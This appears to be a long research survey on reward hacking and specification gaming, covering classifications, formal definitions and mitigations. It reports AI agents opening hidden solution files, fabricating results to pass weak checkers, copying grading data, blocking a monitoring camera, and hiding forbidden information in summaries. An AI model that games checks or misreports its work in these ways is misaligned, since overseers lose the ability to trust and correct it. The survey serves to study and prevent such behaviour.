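The prompts in Hack-Verifiable TextArena leave room for doubt about what the agent is allowed to do. The Wordle prompt tells the agent that it has access to the user's files and names the tools for reading them, but does not forbid any file. A person given the same instructions might well conclude that looking through the files was allowed. The software counts opening the solution file as a hack whatever the reason, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open it out of curiosity.

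They offer two reasons to think that many of the hacks were deliberate. The first is that agents repeated them. In runs of ten Wordle games with memory carried over, an agent often played several games before its first hack, but once it had used the solution file, it almost always did so again. This repetition rules out accident, but it does not show that the agent thought it was doing something wrong, because an agent that believed it was allowed to use the file would also go back to it.

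The models' written reasoning is better evidence. In some examples, a model calls its own plan cheating or an exploit before carrying it out. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had one guess left in Wordle and had found a bug that fills in a short guess with letters from the secret word. It decided against using the bug because the rules required five-letter guesses, but then began looking into where the game stored the secret word, something no rule mentioned. The researchers selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how common such reasoning is, but this one is consistent with an agent that follows the stated rules and treats everything else as permitted.

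Roth and colleagues compared prompts that only asked the agent to win, prompts that also told it to follow the rules, and prompts that forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. The hack rate fell at each step for all five models, but some hacking remained even under the ban. Unstated limits therefore explain some of the hacking but not all of it, because a clear ban should have stopped it if they were the only cause.

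Even the remaining hacks are open to interpretation, because the ban was general. An agent that did not consider reading a file a hack could keep reading files without believing it had disobeyed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by naming the exploit that each test measured. Their instructions nearly eliminated invalid sales but had much less effect in the programming tests. In those tests, a model could pass every check only by matching one deliberately incorrect answer, so ambiguity does little to excuse the hacks that remained.

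A drop in the hack rate doesn't prove that the agents were unaware of the limit, either. A ban may inform an agent of a limit, or it may give more weight to a limit the agent had already worked out. Drivers, for example, slow down when they see a speed camera sign, though most of them already knew the speed limit.

Some agents may also exploit a task because the instructions leave no acceptable way to fail. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate at which they invented a summary of the missing article fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The same kind of permission worked less well in the programming tests. Averaged over all the tests with an impossible task, it greatly reduced exploits by models from OpenAI and xAI but did not reduce exploits by the others.

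Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect prohibitions to work less well in practice than in their tests, because they knew in advance which exploit to forbid. Someone writing instructions for a real task has to guess. If a player had told Sonnet not to break the windows, for example, it might have made a hole in the wall instead.

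## How the failures are classified

Researchers have tried to sort these failures by cause, because an agent that smashes windows needs a different fix from one that drives its racing boat in circles. Their schemes classify the same cases differently, mainly because each starts from a different part of the specification.

### Where the mistake lies

Krakovna and colleagues name three problems. The designer may fail to capture the task in the reward function, as when a robot flipped a block instead of stacking it. The designer may also assume something false about the agent's world, such as that a walking robot can't hook its legs together and slide. The third problem is that the agent may interfere with the specification itself, which they call reward tampering. Because reward functions are stored on computers and preferences in people's heads, an agent in the real world could potentially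 change either. Their example is a system that directs traffic. It could please drivers by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and the distinction between the two is unclear.

Dharna and colleagues divide the failures into two groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it in a way the scoring rules allow. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. They say designers generally fix the first kind by changing what the agent is rewarded for, and the second by changing the environment. The circling boat and the StarCraft shields belong to the first group, and the box surfers to the second. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

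### Faulty rewards and misleading proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt look only at reward functions and distinguish three kinds of error. They illustrate these errors with a traffic simulation in which the designer wants short journeys and little acceleration.

- A misweighted reward measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, for example by penalising acceleration too lightly.
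- An ontological error replaces one measure of a concept with another, such as average journey time with average speed.
- An error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Using average speed as a substitute for journey time can reward an agent for making journeys longer. In the simulation, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it merged. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join. It also made the average journey much longer, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

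Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards of these kinds, and in five cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. Those five were one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological errors and the only error of scope. Nine handmade examples are too few to establish that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighting the right things badly, as these counts might suggest, and the result also depends on how wrong the weights are. One of the misweighted rewards that looked harmless, in the Atari game Riverraid, lowered the true reward when the researchers trained the agent for longer.

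The kinds also overlap. In a simulated epidemic, one reward ignored the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues count this as an ontological error, but one could equally call it a misweighted reward that gives political cost a weight of zero. Some failures don't fit the scheme, including one caused by a mistake in the simulator. In another version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug that held their plane at the start of the level while the game carried on.

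Langosco and colleagues instead classify the misleading proxies that an agent learns even though its reward is correct. Their four kinds of proxy correspond to experiments described earlier.

| Kind of proxy | What the agent learned to pursue |
|---|---|
| Directional | Moving right, instead of getting the coin |
| Location | The upper right corner, instead of the cheese |
| Observation ambiguity | Yellow objects, when the goal in training was a yellow line |
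| Instrumental goal | Keys, which matter only because they open chests |

One agent can learn two of these proxies at once, as the CoinRun agent did when its actor learned a direction and its critic learned a location. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler or more common than the true goal.

An agent may hoard keys because its reward is faulty or because it has learned a misleading proxy, and its behavior alone doesn't show which. Its score does, because in a maze with few chests, hoarding keys earns a high score only if the designer awards points for keys.

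### When a proxy can be hacked

None of these schemes says how accurate a proxy has to be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_true(A) > J_true(B) but J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A),

where J is again the average discounted reward that a policy earns. The definition of an exploitable world model, given earlier, adapts this one.

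Suppose an agent can bring home a diamond, a lump of coal or nothing. The designer values the diamond at 3 and the coal at 1. The reward function correctly gives 3 points for the diamond but gives 2 for the coal.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always bring the diamond | 3 | 3 |
| Always bring the coal | 1 | 2 |
| Always bring nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bring the diamond in half the games, nothing in the rest | 1.5 | 1.5 |

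The two rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But the true reward ranks the last policy above always bringing coal, and the proxy ranks it below, so the pair is hackable. More generally, an agent that brings the diamond with probability p, and otherwise nothing, earns 3p under both rewards, so the rankings conflict whenever p is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the proxy gave 1.1 points for coal, they would conflict only when p is between about 0.33 and 0.37. The conflict disappears only if the proxy gives coal exactly a third of the points it gives the diamond.

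Skalse and colleagues proved that every pair of reward functions is hackable on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that every state is reachable, that there are at least two but finitely many actions, and that reward depends only on the current state and action.

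Doubling every reward falls under the first exception, as does potential-based shaping, which changes every policy's total by the same amount. The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with every policy made by slightly changing its probabilities. It therefore still holds for the set of all policies within some small distance of the best score, and for the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

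The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as all those that never choose at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, some proxy ranks these policies differently without reversing any pair. For example, if the agent can follow only the first three policies in the table, the proxy could give 3 points for the diamond and none for coal. It treats coal and nothing as equal but never ranks the worse of two policies higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this second theorem needs an extra condition. If the list has only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a proxy can only keep that order, reverse it or rank the two as equal, so no interesting proxy exists. The corrected theorem excludes this and other cases where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line.

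Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer may have chosen a different one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of any two sets of rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning only the attic does, because a clean attic then ranks above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

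Like the theorem about world models, the main theorem doesn't imply that training will find a reversed pair, or that the damage will be large. In the diamond example, an agent that maximises the proxy brings home the diamond, which is also the best outcome for the designer. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts excellent behaviour that earns little proxy reward, even though training rarely finds such behaviour. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

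A hackable proxy can still do harm when the agent's abilities are limited. If an agent gets the diamond in only half its attempts, it averages 1.5 points, so it scores higher on the proxy by collecting coal instead. That choice lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1. Here the less skilled agent goes wrong, whereas in the traffic simulation the more capable one did.

### Worse than what?

Because nearly every practical proxy is hackable in this sense, the definition can't separate good proxies from bad ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem by applying the definition to only two policies, the trained one and a reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy the designer picks, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if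 it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it is under the base policy.

This matches ordinary usage better, but whether a training run counts as hacking depends on choices the designer has to make. For example, the robot trained on a model's judgments opened the correct drawer 10.2 percentage points more often after training and the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. If the untrained robot is the base policy and only correct drawers count, the true reward rose and no hacking occurred. If opening the wrong drawer loses as much reward as opening the correct one earns, the true reward fell slightly and the same run counts as hacking.

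The hallucinated Oracle is harder to classify. If the base policy never finds a real or imagined Oracle, both rewards are always zero, so their correlation is undefined and the true reward can't fall any lower. The definition gives the expected answer if the base policy is a competent human player.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the agent with no agent at all. Their baseline value, V₀, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. A second reference value, V⊥, is the value of a world that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

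V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In their Minecraft example, a player has spent a long time building a city and then brings in an agent to help. The city would be worth 100 without the agent, and a random arrangement of blocks is worth 0. An agent expected to leave the player with 95 is catastrophic to degree 0.05, and one expected to leave 10 is catastrophic to degree 0.9. This measures how much value is lost, which schemes based on causes leave out. Leaving the same limit unstated could lead to a few smashed windows or a levelled city. The hallucinating agent in NetHack, by contrast, failed completely at its task but destroyed nothing that anybody valued.

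### Three questions to ask about a failure

A new failure is easier to classify with testable questions, starting with whether the agent scored well in training and in the situation where it failed. A high score suggests a problem with the specification, while a low score suggests a problem with what the agent learned, believes or can do.

Next, a researcher can use the simulator's records of the true state to check whether the events that earned the reward really happened. If they didn't, the success check is faulty. If they did, the designer is rewarding the wrong events, has left out a limit, or has built a world that allows those events to happen in an unintended way.

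The researcher can also move, relabel or replace the object and see whether the behaviour changes. Moving the object shows whether the agent was pursuing the object or a place. Changing its name or tag shows whether the agent or the judge relies on the label, and replacing it with one of another colour or shape shows which features matter. One such test may not be enough. The robot that stacked the decoy cube stopped doing so when the two cubes swapped places, even though the judge had not improved.

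The table applies these questions to six cases.

| Case | High score? | Does the score survive the check? | What happens when the object changes? | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated Oracle | Yes | No, the creature was an ordinary monster | Not tested | The success check relies on appearance |
| Circling boat | Yes | Yes, the boat hit the targets | Not tested | The reward counts a repeatable event |
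| Box surfing | Yes | Yes, the seekers saw the hiders | Locked boxes hinder it | The simulator allows an unplanned use |
| CoinRun agent | Only in training | Yes | The agent still runs right when the coin moves | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Search for the Tea | No | There is no success to check | There is no object to move | A grounding error in the agent's knowledge |
| Smashed windows | Yes, if bringing gold counts as the score | Yes, the gold was real | Not tested | The instruction left out a limit |

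The gaps in the fourth column show where evidence is missing. Nobody has reported replacing the glass in those windows with something as hard as stone. If the agent then used the door, that would support the suspicion that ordinary route-finding code had picked the windows as the easiest way in. For the Tea, the only available test changed the instructions rather than the object, and telling the model to disregard what it knew about the game did seem to help.

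The first two questions have the same answers for the boat and the box surfers, so those questions don't distinguish a flawed reward from a loosely built simulated world. Asking whether the trick would work outside the simulator does distinguish the two problems, because a real boat could circle a lagoon but nobody could surf on a real box.

Comparing scores can also correct a published diagnosis. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and tested four language models from 2025. In a miniature boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, which they call reward hacking. But it averaged only 9.4 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as intended and averaged 24.1. Because the loop earned less than half as much as completing laps, it looks more like a lack of skill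 than specification gaming.

The prompts also left out the goal and how the reward worked. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This was still far below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction, so the missing instruction explains only part of the failure.

### Cases that fall between categories

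In the earliest hide-and-seek arena, hiders escaped by running away forever behind a movable object. Pan and colleagues list this as reward hacking and mention that there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues classify it as a faulty environment, but say they could easily have classified it as a faulty reward, because the researchers added both walls and a penalty. They also blame the environment for the StarCraft units that let the built-in AI fight for them, because the team changed how the boundary worked, but say they would have blamed the reward if the team had added a penalty instead. Because these labels depend on the repair, they are useful for describing past cases but not for choosing which repair to make.

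*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a mathematical reason for some of this overlap. If an error in a learned simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, there is always a faulty reward function for the real environment that reverses it too. But a simulator error can't always reproduce a reversal caused by a faulty reward function. For example, if reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and every policy chooses its buttons without regard to the state of the game, no error about how the game responds can change a policy's total reward.

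Tampering is also hard to separate from ordinary gaming. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state records its effects. The NetHack agent that ate the mold changed the observations used by the success check, which resembles interfering with a sensor, but adding one condition to the check blocked the trick. In the tomato garden, a designer with access to the true state could block the bucket trick in the same way.

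Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, which a model learns during training, from specification gaming, which happens during deployment. A language model that opens a hidden file to win at Wordle may earn no reward at the time. It may have learned to do this in earlier training, but the specification it games is a prompt. Classification schemes that cover only reward functions therefore leave out such cases.

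Grounding errors fit these categories worst because they can occur in almost any part of the system. The tag "chest" on a decorative crate is an error in the simulator, the "bottom" of an upturned block is an error in the success check, and the Tea is an error in the agent. Pan and colleagues' ontological errors differ from these because average speed is measured correctly but is the wrong quantity to measure. Observation ambiguity is a closer match, but an agent that prefers a yellow gem to a red line may perceive both correctly.

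A grounding error can make an agent look safe. One of the gridworlds contains a square marked "I" where the agent may be shut down, and the hidden score measures whether it resists. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3, about the highest possible score. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the "I" for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the square and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the item up. A scheme that sorts failures would miss this case because the agent had a passing score. Replacing the letter with a symbol that doesn't look collectible would better test whether the agent accepts being shut down.

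## How the failures are prevented

In most of the cases so far, people fixed a flaw only after watching an agent exploit it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this patching. It works if people can recognise the bad behaviour, fix it without breaking the agent, replace the agent with the repaired version, and do all this before serious damage occurs. The last two conditions usually hold for game agents. The first is harder to meet, because exploiting a flaw to raise the score looks like progress until somebody watches a game. Five other methods either remove flaws earlier or limit what an agent can do with a flaw that nobody has noticed.

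### Checks on true state and history

A success check with access to the simulator's records can test both whether the world is in the right state and whether the right event caused it. For the phantom crafting table in Minecraft, a check could reject a picture of a table by requiring that the game's count of crafted tables has risen by one and that the four planks needed to make one have left the inventory.

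The agent doesn't need to see these records. Mi and colleagues keep a list of the furniture in their simulated home and the objects on or in each piece. Their software compares this list with the goal to decide whether the robot has succeeded, and also uses the list to calculate the training reward. The robot's policy works from camera images, furniture names and feedback from its tools, so the accurate check doesn't make the task easier.

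History matters most in tasks with several stages. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested language models on office-like work with files and code. In one task, the agent finds the period when a computer service misbehaved, lists the requests from that period, and then looks up the contents of each request. The grader recalculates every stage, so an agent can't skip one by inventing a plausible file. Another task had a weaker submission checker, which confirmed only that a report contained three numbers and that a file for a trained model existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up three believable numbers and saved an empty file. The submission passed the checker, but recalculating the results on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

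Before training starts, a designer can look for easy ways to pass the check, beginning with simple scripts that do nothing, act at random, repeat one rewarded event, or stand where an object blocks the sensor. If a script scores about as well as a competent player, the check is faulty. The designer can then train several agents on the check and watch their highest-scoring games. One agent isn't enough, as the NetHack experiment showed when a reworded prompt hid the flaw in the Oracle check. If one training run in ten finds an exploit, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and getting that chance below 5% takes 29 runs.

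The search also has to use tasks as hard as the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts in Thaman's standard tasks. They took shortcuts in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases in harder versions, which offered the same shortcuts but required about twice as many steps to solve honestly. Those two increases are too small to be conclusive alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models in the study.

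The drawer experiment is the best evidence that true-state checks help during training. Wrong-drawer failures rose far less when the reward came from the simulator's record than when it came from a model's judgments. The main drawback is that these checks need access to the game's records. An accurate record also can't correct a badly chosen condition. The robot that flipped its block had raised the bottom face, and the boat in the lagoon had hit its targets, so both met the conditions they were rewarded for.

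### Hardening the environment

Hardening removes the ways around a task instead of penalising agents for using them. Thaman compared the tasks in an ordinary set-up, where grading scripts and other revealing files sat near the agent's own files, with the same tasks under four added protections. The figures are averages across all models and tasks.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---:|
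| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through from one stage to the next | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files that the task doesn't require | 4.1% |
| A grader outside the agent's workspace, with strict rules for what it accepts | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the protections cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%. Each one alone removed less than half of the exploits. Their separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original 6.5, so some of the protections prevent the same exploits.

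The share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. This suggests that the agents had mostly been taking shortcuts around work they could do. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a folder of grading data and copied them. With the folder gone, it solved the task honestly. An agent that couldn't do the work would fail more often without the shortcut.

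Thaman counted reading the grading data as an exploit, so some of the reduction was bound to follow from removing that data. The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain, because the individual rates for the 13 models average about 4.6%, not 6.5%. The two figures probably come from different mixes of runs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Thaman expects hardening to help less as models find subtler exploits.

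Designers can harden a simulated world by enclosing the arena, fixing the collision error that lets a ramp pass through a wall, and keeping solution files off the computer where the agent runs. However, someone has to think of each loophole first. These protections also don't change the agent's tendency to take shortcuts, so it may take them again in an unprotected game.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

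Neither an accurate check nor a hardened world makes up for something the designer forgot. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent should treat its written reward as evidence about the intended one. The written reward is reliable evidence only in the kind of world the designer had in mind when writing it.

Their method describes a reward by a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as the number of grass squares the agent crosses. Let w* be the intended weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and M̃ the world the designer was thinking of. The probability that the designer would write w̃ is

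P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) counts its features, and π gives the paths an agent would take in M̃ if it pursued the written reward. The formula gives a written reward a higher probability when pursuing it in the familiar world earns more of the intended reward. The constant β sets how good the agent assumes its designer is at writing rewards.

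Bayes' rule turns this around. If φ̃ is the average feature count of those paths, then

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer knew only dirt, grass and a target, and the agent now meets lava. No path in the familiar world crosses lava, so its count in φ̃ is zero, and the lava weight disappears from the exponential and from every term of Z. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about whether lava is good or bad, and the agent's beliefs about it don't change. The reward does provide evidence about grass, because changing the grass weight would have changed which paths count as good in the familiar world.

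An agent has two routes to a target worth 20 points and loses 1 point for each dirt square it crosses. The short route crosses four dirt squares and two lava squares, and the long route crosses ten dirt squares. The designer wrote nothing about lava, so a literal reading of the reward gives lava a value of zero. Suppose the agent considers three values for lava equally likely.

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
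|---|---:|---:|
| −10 | −4 | 10 |
| 0, the literal reading | 16 | 10 |
| +10 | 36 | 10 |
| Average of the three | 16 | 10 |
| Worst of the three | −4 | 10 |

An agent that follows the literal reward takes the short route through the lava. So does an agent that is uncertain about the reward but maximises the average across candidate rewards, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Uncertainty keeps the agent out of the lava only when it is combined with caution. *Inverse Reward Design* does this by choosing the route with the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another option, preferring states whose value varies little from one candidate reward to another.

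Worst-case planning needs a common reference point for the candidate rewards. Adding 100 points to every route under one candidate doesn't change which route scores best under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives a route its lowest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by setting the value of typical behaviour in the familiar world to zero under every candidate.

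In small gridworlds where lava covered 5% of the new maps, a cautious agent entered lava less often than an agent that took the reward literally. Caution also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, so that lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious agent headed for a square that both identified as the target.

In a harder version, the agent had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing the appearance of each square. The method still helped, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Once the classifier labels a lava square "target", the agent loses most of the evidence that the square is unlike anything the designer had seen. For grounding errors in general, an agent that keeps an object's raw appearance alongside its label has more reason to be careful.

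Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious agent would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest using its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The method requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, and it fails if none of the candidates is close to the intended one. It also doesn't help an agent whose network has already learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, because such an agent doesn't plan from a reward.

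For systems that learn a reward from people's judgments, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating how uncertain the learned reward is, often with an ensemble of several reward models that judge the same behaviour. When the models disagree, the system can rely on the reward less. But models trained on the same misleading videos may all make the same mistake.

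### Weighing usefulness against the chance of success

Some agents have the right goal but fail because they try actions that can't work. An affordance filter checks each proposed action against what the object and situation allow.

An early version for games relied on word statistics alone. In *What can you do with a rock?*, Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017) represented words as lists of numbers learned from Wikipedia. They took 15 sensible pairs, such as "sing song" and "open door", and averaged the difference between each verb and its noun. Adding this average to a new noun gave numbers close to those of verbs that suit it. For "sword", the nearest verbs included "vanquish", "unsheathe" and "wield". In each situation, their agent kept 30 such verbs from a list of 1,000, plus a few basic commands. It scored points in 16 of 50 text adventures, compared with 12 for an agent without the filter.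 When it filtered objects as well, its best result rose from 4.45% to 31.45% of a game's maximum score.

The filter made grounding errors of its own. For "apple", the twelve nearest verbs included "install" and "reboot" but not "eat", because on Wikipedia the word refers more often to the company than the fruit. An agent that can choose only from those verbs will never eat the apple, so a wrong filter can do more harm than having no filter.

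*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that chooses a robot's next skill without a strict cut-off. A language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step, and a second network estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation. The robot multiplies the two estimates and carries out the skill with the highest product.

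For an agent that has to open a chest but has not yet picked up the key, the numbers might look like this.

| Action | Useful for the instruction | Likely to work now | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open the chest | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Pick up the key | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Dig with the key | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

If the agent relied only on the language model's estimate of usefulness, it would try to open the chest and fail. Multiplying that estimate by the chance of success ranks picking up the key first. Once the agent holds the key, its chance of opening the chest might rise to 0.95, which would make the product for opening the chest 0.57 if the estimate of usefulness stays at 0.6.

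In a test kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% when it used the language model's estimates alone. For 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the can, the filter raised the rate from 18% to 64%, but that is a change of only five instructions, from two to seven. The robot successfully carried out 74% of all the instructions in the test kitchen and 60% in a real office kitchen.

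Ahn and colleagues attributed 35% of the errors to the affordance estimates and the rest to the language model, which handled requests like a snack "that isn't an apple" poorly. That model dates from 2022, and current ones handle such requests far better. The affordance estimates have a more lasting weakness, because the network learns them from attempts that a person or program has marked as successes, so a faulty success check makes the estimates faulty too. If a check had counted a hand held in front of an object as a successful grasp, the network would have given "pick up the object" a high chance of success almost anywhere.

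Newer systems often let the environment reject an impossible action and report the reason. In Mi and colleagues' 2026 system, software checks each tool call before running it and returns invalid calls to the agent as feedback. The system doesn't have to estimate in advance whether an action is possible, but the agent loses a turn on each invalid call, and a valid call can still be useless.

A high product also doesn't make an action acceptable. Smashing a window is useful for getting into a house and almost certain to work.

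### Asking which object

If a room contains two keys, "pick up the key" is useful and feasible for both, so a filter cannot distinguish between them. The agent may have to ask which one is meant, and asking is worthwhile if it takes fewer steps than a guess would waste on average. Suppose that taking the wrong key wastes 40 steps and a question takes 5. If the keys are equally likely to be right, guessing wastes 20 steps on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent is 95% sure of one key, guessing wastes only 2 steps on average, so it should take that key.

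Mi and colleagues built a simulated home in which an agent can practise asking such questions. When the agent finds objects, the software numbers them in the camera image so that the agent can refer to one particular doughnut instead of "the doughnut". A language model plays the user and answers based on a private list of preferences and the history of what the agent has seen. The agent learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

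On a physical robot, the trained agent completed 47 of 60 tasks of all kinds (78.3%). It did considerably worse on the deliberately vague tasks, where it often asked no questions. An agent that is confident in a wrong interpretation will calculate that a question isn't worth the time. For example, the gridworld agent that mistook the shutdown square for a collectible item had no reason to ask what the "I" meant.

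Questions also take up the time of the person who answers, and that person has to know the answer.

### Rewarding foresight that people understand

A more general approach is to restrict what training can discover. Many exploits need several steps that earn nothing until the last one. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds them because it credits early actions with the rewards that come later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this credit in a method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step i, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

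rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't enter the calculation. This is like setting the discount factor to zero and letting the overseer supply the foresight.

The test environment is a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole. If pushing in one box as intended takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 30, the agent scores 0.90 for the first and 1.70 for the second.

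An agent given ordinary training with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the agent trained with MONA did not. When the MONA agent considers pushing a box towards the camera, the second point doesn't count because it lies in the future, and the overseer has no reason to approve of the push. Potential-based shaping would not have prevented the trick, because the trick is the best policy under this reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced the result. Ordinary training led to the trick 91.5% of the time, and MONA with an ideal overseer never did.

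This test is easy because the overseer is ideal. Farquhar and colleagues calculated its approval from a policy that already solved the task honestly, which a designer normally doesn't have. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which made the trick more likely. Even with large errors, though, the agent performed well without the trick at some horizons.

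The source of the approval matters more than its accuracy. In another experiment, a language model had to summarize loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decide on them from the summaries. The data was designed so that nationality predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, while MONA did not. But when approval depended on the decisions that an unchanging copy of the model made from each summary, the model hid nationality in its summaries again.

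Rewarding observed results works best when the designer can write a complete check of the true state. If the check may have a flaw that nobody can see, rewarding observed results leads the agent to it, so the overseer should base approval on predicted results instead.

MONA can't prevent an exploit that is rewarded in a single step. In the tomato garden, the bucket square gives its reward immediately, so only strong disapproval from the overseer could outweigh it. MONA is more likely to prevent the hallucinated Oracle exploit, because the reward for eating the mold comes much later and an overseer is unlikely to recommend eating it as a way to reach the Oracle.

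Agents trained with MONA miss some discoveries, because a move as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37 would get little approval. Farquhar and colleagues do prove that an ideally trained agent performs at least as well as an expert if approval reflects what the expert would achieve from each position. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, whose exploits people could still detect and patch, and presented it as preparation for stronger systems.

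### Staying close to a trusted policy

Training can also penalise an agent for moving too far from a trusted policy, such as one that imitates human players. Researchers call this regularisation. A common version compares the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the situations the policies reach instead, because one unusual turn can take a boat into a lagoon where it spends the rest of the game.

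Their method, ORPO, maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ · √χ², with χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1.

J_proxy is the average reward. μ(s, a) is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends taking action a in state s, and μ_ref is the same share for the trusted policy. Suppose the course is divided into two places, the lagoon and everywhere else, and human players spend 1% of their time in the lagoon. An agent that spends 2% of its time there has a √χ² of about 0.1, and one that spends 90% there has about 8.9. Whether the penalty keeps the boat out depends on λ and how many points the lagoon offers.

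The theory sets λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the trusted policy and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.6, λ is 0.8σ, while for one with a correlation of 0.95 it is only 0.31σ. A designer who doesn't know the true reward has to guess r.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for departing from the starting policy in five environments where unrestricted training led to reward hacking. In two of them, glucose monitoring and a simulated pandemic, penalizing differences in actions brought no improvement over the starting policy, whatever the strength of the penalty. Penalizing differences in the situations reached is harder in practice because it requires another network to estimate how the trained and starting policies differ.

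Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further by dropping the assumption that the written proxy is the right thing to maximise. Like the cautious agent facing lava, theirs considers every reward that fits the evidence, which here means every reward with correlation r to the proxy, and prepares for the worst. If both rewards have an average of 0 and a spread of 1 under the trusted policy, the agent's true improvement over that policy is at least

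r · J_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − J_proxy²).

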